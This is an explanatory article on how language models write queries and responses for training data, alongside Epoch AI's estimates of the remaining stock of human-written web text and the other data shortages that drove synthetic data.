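# Query synthesis and response synthesis in training data for language models, and the shortage of human-written web text

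## The two halves of a training example, and who writes them

Query synthesis and response synthesis both use a language model to write part of the training data for large language models. In query synthesis, the model writes new questions, instructions or tasks. In response synthesis, it writes new answers to existing questions. One reason to use a model is that good examples are slow and expensive for people to write. The public web, which supplied most of the text for earlier models, also contains a limited amount of human writing, and a common explanation for the importance of generated data is that this supply was running out.

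In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert counts training data as synthetic if an AI model generated any part of it. This includes both an entire textbook written by a model and a question from a human forum paired with a model's answer.

### How a model trains on text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

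Pretraining, the first and largest stage, does this over web pages, books and code. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes web collections, the largest of which contain more than a hundred trillion tokens. The resulting model continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

Post-training turns this into something that answers. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples that each consist of a query and a good response. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For one example it is

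loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the query, y is the response and yₜ is the response's t-th token. A response token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The sum covers only the response tokens. The query appears after the bar as a condition, so the model reads it but isn't trained to produce it. The model learns to write the kind of text in the response when it is in the kind of situation the query sets up.

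These datasets have grown, though they are still tiny next to a pretraining corpus. By Lambert's figures, Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 queries and about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million queries and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million queries and 10 billion tokens. The average rose from roughly 190 tokens per query to 500, then to more than 8,000. Since Tülu 3, almost all the growth has been in the responses, which in datasets like OpenThoughts 3 include a reasoning trace, the written-out steps before the final answer.

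In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the developer supplies a query and a way to check answers, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, but no response. The model being trained writes several responses, and a verifier, meaning whatever does the checking, marks each one. Training then makes the responses that passed more probable. The developer's effort goes into finding queries whose answers a program can check.

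Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as next-token prediction on a mix of high-quality general text, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and specialist material.

When one model writes data and another trains on it, researchers call the first the teacher and the second the student. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the teacher and the much smaller Llama 2 7B Chat as the student. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the teacher scored 94.6% and the student, before training on the new data, scored 15.0%. The same model can also be both teacher and student. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, a model answers each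 programming prompt once and then fine-tunes on its unchecked answers.

Lambert points out that the word "distillation" in that title has two meanings. In the technical sense, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In everyday use, the word means training a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote, which includes response synthesis with a strong teacher.

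### The pair and its two factors

One can think of a training example as a draw from a probability distribution over pairs, and any such distribution splits in two:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A training example can be modelled as a query x drawn from p(x), followed by a response y drawn from p(y | x). The distribution p(x) determines how often each query appears. In a school maths set, for example, most queries are shopping and travel problems and almost none are calculus. The distribution p(y | x) determines what a response to a given query looks like. Response synthesis keeps p(x) and takes p(y | x) from a teacher model, while query synthesis changes p(x).

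*A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) writes the two operations out in this notation. What it names "labeling" draws x from an existing set 𝒳 and y from the teacher's distribution p_T:

x ~ 𝒳,  y ~ p_T(y | I ⊕ c ⊕ x)

I is an instruction to the teacher, c is a handful of worked examples, and ⊕ means joining pieces of text together. In "expansion" the teacher writes both halves:

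x ~ p_T(x | I ⊕ c),  y ~ p_T(y | I ⊕ x)

As the formulas show, labeling cannot add a query that 𝒳 lacks. If a teacher solves each of 1,000 maths problems 32 times, the set has 32,000 examples but still only 1,000 problems. Expansion adds new queries, but they usually have no human answers, so the teacher has to supply y as well. If a new query makes no sense, the teacher will normally answer it anyway, and the student trains on both the query and the answer.

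Researchers can work on one half and ignore the other. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), for instance, changes only how the teacher model generates responses, and its method works with instructions from any source.

The same distribution also factors as p(y) · p(x | y), where a person writes the text y and a model then writes a query x that the text would answer. This is a fourth combination of authors, and rewriting a whole document, with no query, gives a fifth.

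| Query x | Response y | Where the factors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | People supply both |
| Human | Model | Queries from people, responses from a teacher (response synthesis) |
| Model | Model | Both from models (query synthesis, then response synthesis) |
| Model, to fit an existing text | Human | The model works backwards from y to x |
| None | Human document, rewritten by a model | No pair; the student trains on the whole document |

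### One problem, five ways

**Human query, human response.** A teacher writes, "Pens cost $2 for 3. How much do 12 pens cost?" A person writes the solution underneath, ending in $8. The GSM8K training set has 7,473 problems at about this level.

In some training examples, a person writes the query and a model writes the response. Suppose the query asks for the price of 12 pens sold at 3 for $2, and the model solves it twice. One solution finds that 12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 × $2 = $8. The other starts from the price of one pen, two thirds of a dollar, and multiplies by 12. A student model trained on both sees two ways to reach the same answer. A third attempt might multiply 12 by $2 and get $24, but a program can discard it because the original problem came with an answer. STaR, a method from 2022, trained a model on its own solutions after a check of this kind.

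**Model query, model response.** Here the model writes the question too. It might lightly reword the original as "A shop sells three pens for $2. What does a dozen cost?" The answer is still $8. Chan and colleagues distinguish "question rephrasing" from "new question" by whether the final answer stays the same. A rephrased question can in principle keep the original response, but in their experiments they assumed that no such responses existed and had the teacher answer every question.

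A harder variant reads, "Pens cost $2 for 3, and orders of more than ten pens get 25% off. How much do 12 pens cost?" Twelve pens qualify for the discount, so the price is $8 × 0.75 = $6. The old answer of $8 is now wrong, but the error is easy to miss because a careless solver would also write $8.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *MuggleMath*, produced variants like this in bulk. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alter each GSM8K problem in five ways: change the numbers, introduce fractions or percentages, combine concepts, add a condition, or make the problem more complex. The pen discount makes two of these changes at once. Each round produced 37,365 new problems without known answers, so they could not filter out wrong solutions by comparing final answers. Instead, they relied mainly on GPT-4, the strongest model they had, to write the solutions.

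*MetaMath* (2023) gets around the missing answer in some of its questions by working backwards from a solved problem. It hides one of the problem's numbers, states the result, and asks for the hidden number. The pen problem becomes "Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys x pens and pays $8. What is x?" The answer, 12, is known because it was in the original question.

**Model query, human response.** If a paragraph on a stationer's web page explains how its packs of pens are priced, a model can write the question that the paragraph answers. *FineInstructions* (2026) does this at the scale of pretraining. Its pipeline takes about 18 million instruction templates drawn from real users' queries, matches them to human-written documents and fills them in, which yields billions of pairs. A model can then be pretrained from scratch on pairs alone, so the usual order of training on documents first and pairs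 later is optional.

**A rewritten document.** A model could also turn the stationer's page into a short tutorial or an encyclopedia entry, keeping the prices. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens made by rewriting web text. This case overlaps with the previous one, because a model can also rewrite a page as a list of questions and answers.

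### Does it matter which model writes which half?

In the MuggleMath experiments, Li and colleagues varied the query writer and the response writer separately. Their smallest student, LLaMA 7B, scored 35.9% on GSM8K after training on the human examples alone. Adding about 25,000 examples with both queries and responses written by GPT-3.5 raised the score to 41.3%. Adding about as many with queries by GPT-3.5 and responses by GPT-4 raised it to 51.1%. Changing the query writer made very little difference. With GPT-4 writing the responses, the student scored 51.6% when trained with GPT-3.5's queries and 52.3% when trained with GPT-4's.

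The choice of model can matter for writing queries. Chan and colleagues tried several query writers on the same benchmark and found that accuracy fell by about 15% when Llama 2 7B wrote new questions, but held up well when a weak model rephrased existing ones. GPT-3.5 was far stronger than Llama 2 7B, so both results can hold if writing a sound new problem requires a minimum level of skill, beyond which more skill helps little, though two experiments on grade-school arithmetic aren't enough to establish this.

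In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert judges that models have largely taken over writing the responses used in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to models of GPT-4's class. For preference data, where someone picks the better of two responses, he reports that academic work finds model judgements perform about as well as human ones, but that the leading companies still guard their human data as an advantage. He says benchmarks still need human authors. His account is a practitioner's summary (he co-wrote Tülu 3) rather than a measurement, and companies publish little that outsiders could use to check it.

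### Other names, other maps

This vocabulary is not standard. Papers may call a query a prompt, question, instruction, problem or input, and a response an answer, completion, solution, output or reasoning path. The operations also have several names. Li and colleagues write of query augmentation and response augmentation, Chan and colleagues of answer augmentation, and others of question augmentation or problem synthesis. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) uses "instruction synthesis" for the step in which a model writes, from each reference example, ten new instructions on the same subject and ten that call for the same skills, and "response synthesis" for the next step, in which the model answers each instruction and revises the answer. Chan and colleagues also use "query" for a single request to a model, so their "query budget" counts requests.

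The surveys mostly divide the field in other ways. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* comes closest to the two factors. Besides "labeling" and "expansion", it has "data curation", in which the teacher writes both halves from a topic or another description instead of from examples. Three more categories cover signals other than plain teacher text, such as feedback on the student's attempts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models*, separate augmentation, which works on existing data, from synthesis, which creates new data, and then sort methods by stage of a model's life. They count labelling unlabelled data as augmentation and writing solutions to maths problems as synthesis, so response synthesis falls under both.

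*On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers the three steps in the order its title lists them. It says generated data should be faithful, meaning coherent and correct, and diverse. Faithfulness mainly concerns responses and diversity mainly concerns queries, though responses can also lack diversity, as when 32 solutions are nearly identical.

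Other surveys sort synthetic data by method. Yang and colleagues distinguish data that a model writes from a prompt, data it makes by transforming an existing corpus, and data produced by several models interacting. For mid-training, Tu and colleagues use the categories distillation, extraction and evolution. Extraction means collecting question-and-answer pairs that people had already written on web pages, so it barely counts as synthesis. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training*, cover post-training and split generation into instruction-driven, knowledge-guided and adversarial. Adversarial generation produces examples designed to expose a model's weaknesses. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, classify by text versus code and by the number of examples in the prompt.

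These classifications differ widely. Luo and colleagues put Self-Instruct, an early method for generating new instructions from 175 human-written ones, under data selection, while Yang and colleagues put it under prompt-based generation. Nadăs and colleagues wrongly describe it as a search for a model's mistakes.

A newer division puts some synthetic queries in the same category as synthetic responses. *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline as a set of seed questions, a teacher, and a protocol that uses the teacher to turn those questions into training data. Source expansion means adding real questions from outside the set or changing the teacher. Everything else is fixed-source synthesis, including new questions that a model derives from the old ones. The pen problem with the discount and a second solution to the original pen problem are therefore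 both fixed-source synthesis.

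## Estimating how much human-written text is left

Whether developers need models to write training data depends partly on how much human writing they have left to use. *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, by the privacy-technology nonprofit OpenMined, quotes Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" and argues against it. Both the evidence and the answer depend on what such a claim means. It could be about all the text on the public web, or only the part that is good enough to train on. It could also be a loose way of saying that good text still exists but site owners no longer let developers collect it.

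Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the effective stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens. They compared this supply with projected demand and expected language models to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032.

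### Counting the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the size of the web. They estimated the size of the index from the number of results Google reports for individual words. If a word appears in one page out of every thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, then the index holds about 250 billion pages.

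Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from the result counts for 100 words, ranging from very common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion. The estimates varied widely between words, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They also depend on the source of the counts, since Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface used in the study.

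For the amount of text on a page they turned to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been archiving web pages since 2008. The average page in its archive has about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the code and formatting are gone, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The middle values multiply out to

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, so the estimate comes from a simulation that drew each one from its plausible range. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

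As a check, they also calculated the total a second way, from the number of internet users. They used user statistics from the big platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled that figure to the number of users in each earlier year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text behind logins, which search engines can't index, so they treat it as an upper bound on the indexed web.

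The supply of human-written web text grows slowly. Google's index has stayed at roughly the same size for a decade, even though people keep writing. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or Google may cap its index and drop the least useful pages. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the supply grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

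### From raw text to an effective stock

Much of this text is not worth training on. Based on two experiments from 2023, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss. Penedo and colleagues filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl and got a 5-trillion-token dataset that beat collections built from curated sources. Marion and colleagues pruned web text by increasing amounts and got the best model when they kept about 10% of the original.

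Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for repetition, because a model can learn something from a second or third pass over the same text. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. They lowered the upper limit from 15 to 5, since reaching 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers normally make.

A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and if repetition triples the value of those tokens, the effective stock is about 300 trillion. The 90% interval for that estimate runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

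The 300 trillion figure counts some tokens more than once. The distinct, usable text behind it is 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion. This is the range to compare with the size of a dataset that a model trains on once, a distinction that people who quote the 300 trillion figure often miss.

### How much text a training run needs

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first extends a trend fitted to the training set sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Those sizes grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The largest known sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3 had 15 trillion), so at that rate the largest sets would pass 1,000 trillion tokens before the end of the decade.

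The other projection starts from computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out, for a fixed amount of computation, how large a model should be and how much text it should see. Their result goes by the name of one of their models, Chinchilla. It calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a parameter being one of the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training also takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With C for the total number of operations, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, that gives two equations:

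C = 6 · N · D

D = 20 · N

Substituting N = D / 20 into the first gives C = (6/20) · D², and therefore

D = √(20 · C / 6)

The best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the training text and the model size.

Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run on 15 trillion tokens trains a model with 750 billion parameters and takes 6 × 750 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.8 × 10²⁵, operations. If the developer had 400 times the compute, the best dataset and model would each be 20 times larger, because both grow with the square root of compute. The model would have 15 trillion parameters, and training it would use 300 trillion tokens, the whole effective stock of human-written text.

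The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 400-fold increase would take a little under four years. Fivefold growth in compute also implies that datasets should grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. This is close to the historical trend of 2.4, so the two projections agree until about 2030. After that, limits on chips, electricity and money slow growth in the compute-based projection. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight.

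### When demand meets supply

In the combined projection, the largest training set reaches the size of the effective stock in 2028 (median estimate, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032). By then the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens, and the training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. "Fully used" means that one run trains on as much text as the stock can usefully supply. The next model can reuse that text but can't train on more.

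The projected date when human-written text runs out is not very sensitive to the size of the stock, because demand that grows 2.4 times a year grows tenfold in about 2.6 years. The 90% interval for the effective stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and moving from the low end to the high end would delay the date by only 2.6 years. For the same reason, a newly found source of text that doubled the supply would delay it by less than a year.

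How developers use their compute matters more. The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but a company with many users also pays every time the model writes an answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which researchers call overtraining. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, about ten times the recommended ratio.

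At fixed compute, overtraining by some factor multiplies the data needed by the square root of that factor. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by 5 times, which needs 2.2 times the text, would use up the stock by 2027, earlier than without overtraining. Overtraining by 100 times would need ten times the text and would have used up the stock by 2025. They thought factors as high as 100 could make commercial sense, depending on how much demand grows as models improve.

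A developer can also train a bigger model on the same text. In a toy calculation, this is equivalent to scaling up compute by a factor of up to about 100, after which the gains level off. Developers could therefore keep improving models for a while after text runs short, but more slowly.

### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch's first estimate, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. Its historical and compute-based projections both had median dates in the first half of 2024, with the compute-based one slightly earlier. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040. The researchers also polled some of their own team, who put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040 at about 20%.

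Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from their definitions of good text. The first modelled high-quality data as a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Curated text is scarce, so the estimate was about 10 trillion tokens. After Penedo and colleagues showed that well-filtered web text could do better than curated collections, the estimate of good text rose about fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these two changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the new figure.

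The 2022 forecast came true in a narrow sense. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 10 trillion that Epoch had counted as high-quality, and about when Epoch had expected a training set to pass that amount. But training sets could keep growing, because developers had become better at finding good text in what had looked like bad text. Whether good text has run out therefore depends on the filter as well as the web, and anyone who says it has run out should say what they count as good. The second forecast could also underestimate the supply of usable text, or it could overestimate it if the hardest and most useful material, such as worked solutions to difficult problems, turns out to be much scarcer than filtered web text in general.

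### Training sets since the forecast

If the largest training sets had kept growing from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 at 2.4 times a year, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. Published figures are well below that. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens collected up to March 2026. The model in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a research paper from November, was trained on 5 trillion. Both training sets are smaller than Llama 3's from two years earlier.

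These two models are weak evidence about the leaders, because neither comes from one of the companies with the largest training budgets. Those companies rarely publish the sizes of their training sets, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were missing from Epoch's own historical data for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the lack of openness about training data among its main evidence gaps. If the leaders did follow the trend to 58 trillion tokens, they have now used between a quarter of the distinct usable text and slightly more than all of it. That range is too wide to be of much help, but it does mean that it was reasonable to worry about 2026, the early end of Epoch's interval.

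The stock is clearly not used up for everyone else. Motif 3's training corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens is between 6% and 25% of the distinct usable text. About 70% of it came from a collection that Nvidia had released publicly, so the developers did not have to crawl most of the corpus themselves.

Comparisons like these are approximate because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each token. The Motif tokenizer puts in more than most. Its developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers they compared it with.

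The smaller model shows why demand for text could exceed what the Chinchilla rule predicts. It has 69 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token, which saves a great deal of computation. Counting only those active parameters, its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. For that much computation, the rule recommends roughly 0.6 trillion tokens, but the model was trained on about eight times that many. The rule describes dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so a forecast based on compute and the Chinchilla ratio will tend to underestimate how much text models of this design use.

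### Blocked crawlers and AI-written pages

Site owners can restrict access to their text by asking automated crawlers to stay away, through a file called robots.txt, or by forbidding copying in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied common training sets and found that these restrictions had increased rapidly in the year to 2024. By the end of that period, robots.txt files fully restricted more than 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the corpus.

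The 28% matters more than the 5% because the sites that restrict crawling are disproportionately the ones whose text developers want most. But crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and new rules don't affect the copies that developers already hold. C4 itself is still easy to download. The restrictions therefore do little to reduce the existing stock of text. They mainly limit who can lawfully collect new text, which favours companies that crawled early or can pay. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google signing deals for material from Reddit and news publishers.

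A second problem with new pages is that people didn't write all of them. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots dating from January 2021 to July 2026. The researchers ran the text through software that estimates how much of a page an AI wrote or edited. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

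The 10% estimate is more reliable than the 35%. The software also flagged about 1% of the pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was very little AI text to find, so perhaps one percentage point of the 10% is false positives. The 35% comes from at most about 1,500 pages in a monthly sample, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Pew Research Center warns that these dated pages aren't a random selection of the web, but notes that a separate analysis, based on the Internet Archive, also produced a figure of 35% for newly published sites.

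The share of AI writing also varies by type of domain. In January 2026 the software flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

Model-written text has little effect on the estimated size of the stock. Removing a tenth of the 510 trillion tokens is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which spans a factor of 16, and the text that people wrote before 2022 is still in the archives. The effect on growth is larger. If the web grows by at most 10% a year and models help write a third of the new pages, the supply of purely human text grows by less than 7% a year, while demand more than doubles. Developers must also filter the new pages with imperfect software or accept some model output in their training data, which risks model collapse, the gradual loss of variety and accuracy in models trained on the output of earlier ones.

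### Languages with less text

Villalobos and colleagues concede that Google's index and Common Crawl may under-represent the non-Western web. They cite an estimate that English makes up only 20% of web content, whereas about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. Correcting for this would raise their total by at most a factor of 2.25, which by the arithmetic above would move the date by about a year.

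Much less text is available to a developer who wants only one language. Chinese has more than a billion speakers but makes up only around 5% of Common Crawl's pages, partly because so much Chinese writing is in apps that crawlers can't access. A language with 5% of the indexed web would have about 25 trillion raw tokens, of which 2.5 trillion to 10 trillion would be usable. Motif 3's training set has 12.5 trillion tokens, so a developer who wanted one that size in Chinese alone would already be short of text, years before the worldwide date of 2028. These estimates are rough, and a Chinese company with access to domestic platforms could get considerably more text.

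Human-written text is already scarce in smaller languages. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with few digital resources.

### Human data outside the public text web

People also produce a great deal of data that isn't public text. Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimated how much the main sources contain, counting one image or one second of video as about 30 tokens of text. They did not adjust these estimates for quality.

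| Source | Rough size, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion |
| Social media and other closed platforms | 760 trillion |
| Instant messages | more than 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 625 trillion a year |
| Images | 300 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion |

The value of 30 tokens is a compromise. One study estimated that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text, while the software that feeds images to models typically turns each one into hundreds of tokens, and 30 is about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The video estimate seems too low given the paper's own figures. YouTube receives about a trillion seconds of new video a year, which at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion tokens over ten years. The paper gives 100 trillion at this step, before scaling up from YouTube to the whole web. The corrected total for video would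 be about 4,000 trillion tokens, which is still within the order-of-magnitude accuracy intended for these estimates.

The estimate for closed platforms is just as rough. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total text on all platforms by dividing the amount of text on a single platform by that platform's share of web traffic. They got 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook and 140 trillion using Reddit, and averaged the results.

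Adding text from platforms and messages to the indexed web could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will gain even that much time, because people wrote their messages without expecting anyone to train on them, the legal obstacles are serious, and competing companies each hold part of the text. The text is probably also worse than web text on average, since a typical WhatsApp message has fewer than six words.

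The technical supplement to the *International AI Safety Report* puts high-quality text on the public internet at about 10¹³ (10 trillion) tokens. It cites the 2024 version of the Epoch paper, but the figures in that paper are 30 to 50 times higher. Epoch estimated 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in 2022 and later abandoned that estimate, and Motif 3 alone trained on more. For images, the supplement gives a range of 10⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. The lower end would be about 300 photographs, so it must be a misprint. The range for video, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, fits Epoch's estimate. The largest figure is 10¹⁷ tokens a year for readings from internet-connected devices, but these are unlikely to teach a model much about language.

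The supplement has no figures for private data or scanned books. Google counted about 130 million distinct book titles in the world in 2010. At 100,000 tokens each, they would come to roughly 13 trillion tokens, about the size of Motif 3's training set. Books are valuable for their quality, but there are too few to change the forecast.

Developers could also pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year. That is comparable to the amount of text in Common Crawl, but the wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for particular kinds of writing can make sense at a much smaller scale.

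In a later article on whether scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens could be available by that year, counting images, video and audio as well as text. This assumes that the other kinds of data could roughly triple what text alone provides. (The article gives the size of the indexed web as 500 trillion words, apparently a mistake for tokens.) The upper end of the range is 50 times the lower end, mostly because nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning or language from a minute of video.

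Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. By the square-root rule, this calls for about 32 times the data. Starting from 15 trillion tokens, that would be nearly 500 trillion, well above the effective stock of 300 trillion. Epoch's researchers still expect developers to find enough data, and say that non-text data and model-written text could fill the gap.

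## Why a shortage of text led to generated data, and which other shortages did

The shortage of web text explains one part of synthetic data well, the rewriting of documents for pretraining. Most of the rest grew out of shortages that more web pages would not have relieved. Researchers were already publishing methods for generating training data in 2022, while Epoch AI's median date for using up the effective stock of web text is 2028. Many accounts still give the exhaustion of the web as the reason for synthetic data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does so in nearly the same words that Epoch AI used to introduce the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues.

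### Text, pairs and problems

Pretraining needs text in bulk. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measure how short it is with a ratio:

α = human text available ÷ text that the compute calls for

The denominator of α, the amount of text a run could use effectively with its compute, comes from the Chinchilla rule. If α is below 1, the run is data-bound because there is less text than it could use. Yu and Xiong put α at about 0.1 for the next generation of the largest models, assuming that today's largest runs already use all the available text and that 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, so its developer would need 125 trillion after the same increase in compute. Epoch's estimates imply 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable web text, which would put α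 between 0.4 and 1.6. Rewriting suits this shortage because one document can yield several versions, and nobody has to supply a question or an answer.

Post-training needs instructions paired with good responses. GPT-3 had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens but had seen too few such pairs. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found in *SELF-INSTRUCT* that it usually met an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't know when to stop. The pairs are hard for people to write because inventing a task takes creativity and solving it takes expertise, so the team had GPT-3 write both the instructions and the responses. After GPT-3 was trained on about 52,000 generated instructions and their responses, with no new web text, its score for overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human annotations and private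 user data, scored 40.8.

Written-out reasoning was also in short supply. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from thousands of questions that had answers but no written steps connecting them. Paying people to write the steps was expensive, and doing so for every interesting problem was "infeasible". The experiment isolates the effect of the missing reasoning unusually well, because the comparison model trained on the same questions and answers without it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model that trained on its own reasoning scored 12.5 points higher than the comparison model. It came within half a point of a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

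In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so the shortage shifts to hard queries whose answers can be checked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external scarcity, such as too little expert annotation or written-out reasoning, from internal scarcity, where the model makes too few attempts or its attempts are too short. More text would do little for internal scarcity, which comes largely from the amount of computation those attempts require.

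It isn't clear how many problems reinforcement learning needs. In one experiment that Yu and colleagues review, training on a single problem gave results comparable to training on 7,500. The training may have mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, we can learn little from the result about how many problems it takes to teach a model something new.

A project can be short of queries in one subject and of responses in another. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For mathematics, the developers already had about 250 million distinct problems, many of them templated arithmetic. Two existing models solved these, producing 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions with reasoning. For programming, the developers used models to write the tasks as well, 259 million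 of them.

### When the web began to run out in print

Epoch published its first forecast in the same year as STaR and Self-Instruct, but both of those projects gave other reasons for generating data. The early work on synthetic pretraining text had another aim, which was to get by with less text. For TinyStories, researchers had a model write stories around three words drawn at random from a list of 1,500. They wanted to find out how small a model could be and still have certain abilities, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of data synthesis and augmentation. Microsoft's phi-1.5 (2023), which had 1.3 billion parameters and trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models.

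The argument that human-written text was running out was established by October 2024, when Wang and colleagues opened their survey by warning of a "looming data exhaustion crisis". They also cited the cost of collecting data and concerns about privacy. They counted 250 publications on data synthesis and augmentation for language models.

Two months later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the argument its slogan at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Pre training Is Dead*, a transcript on a personal blog, he said that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said "we've achieved peak data". The industry was already open to this argument. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* had relayed his remark to Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled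 off, and a Bloomberg report that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointing.

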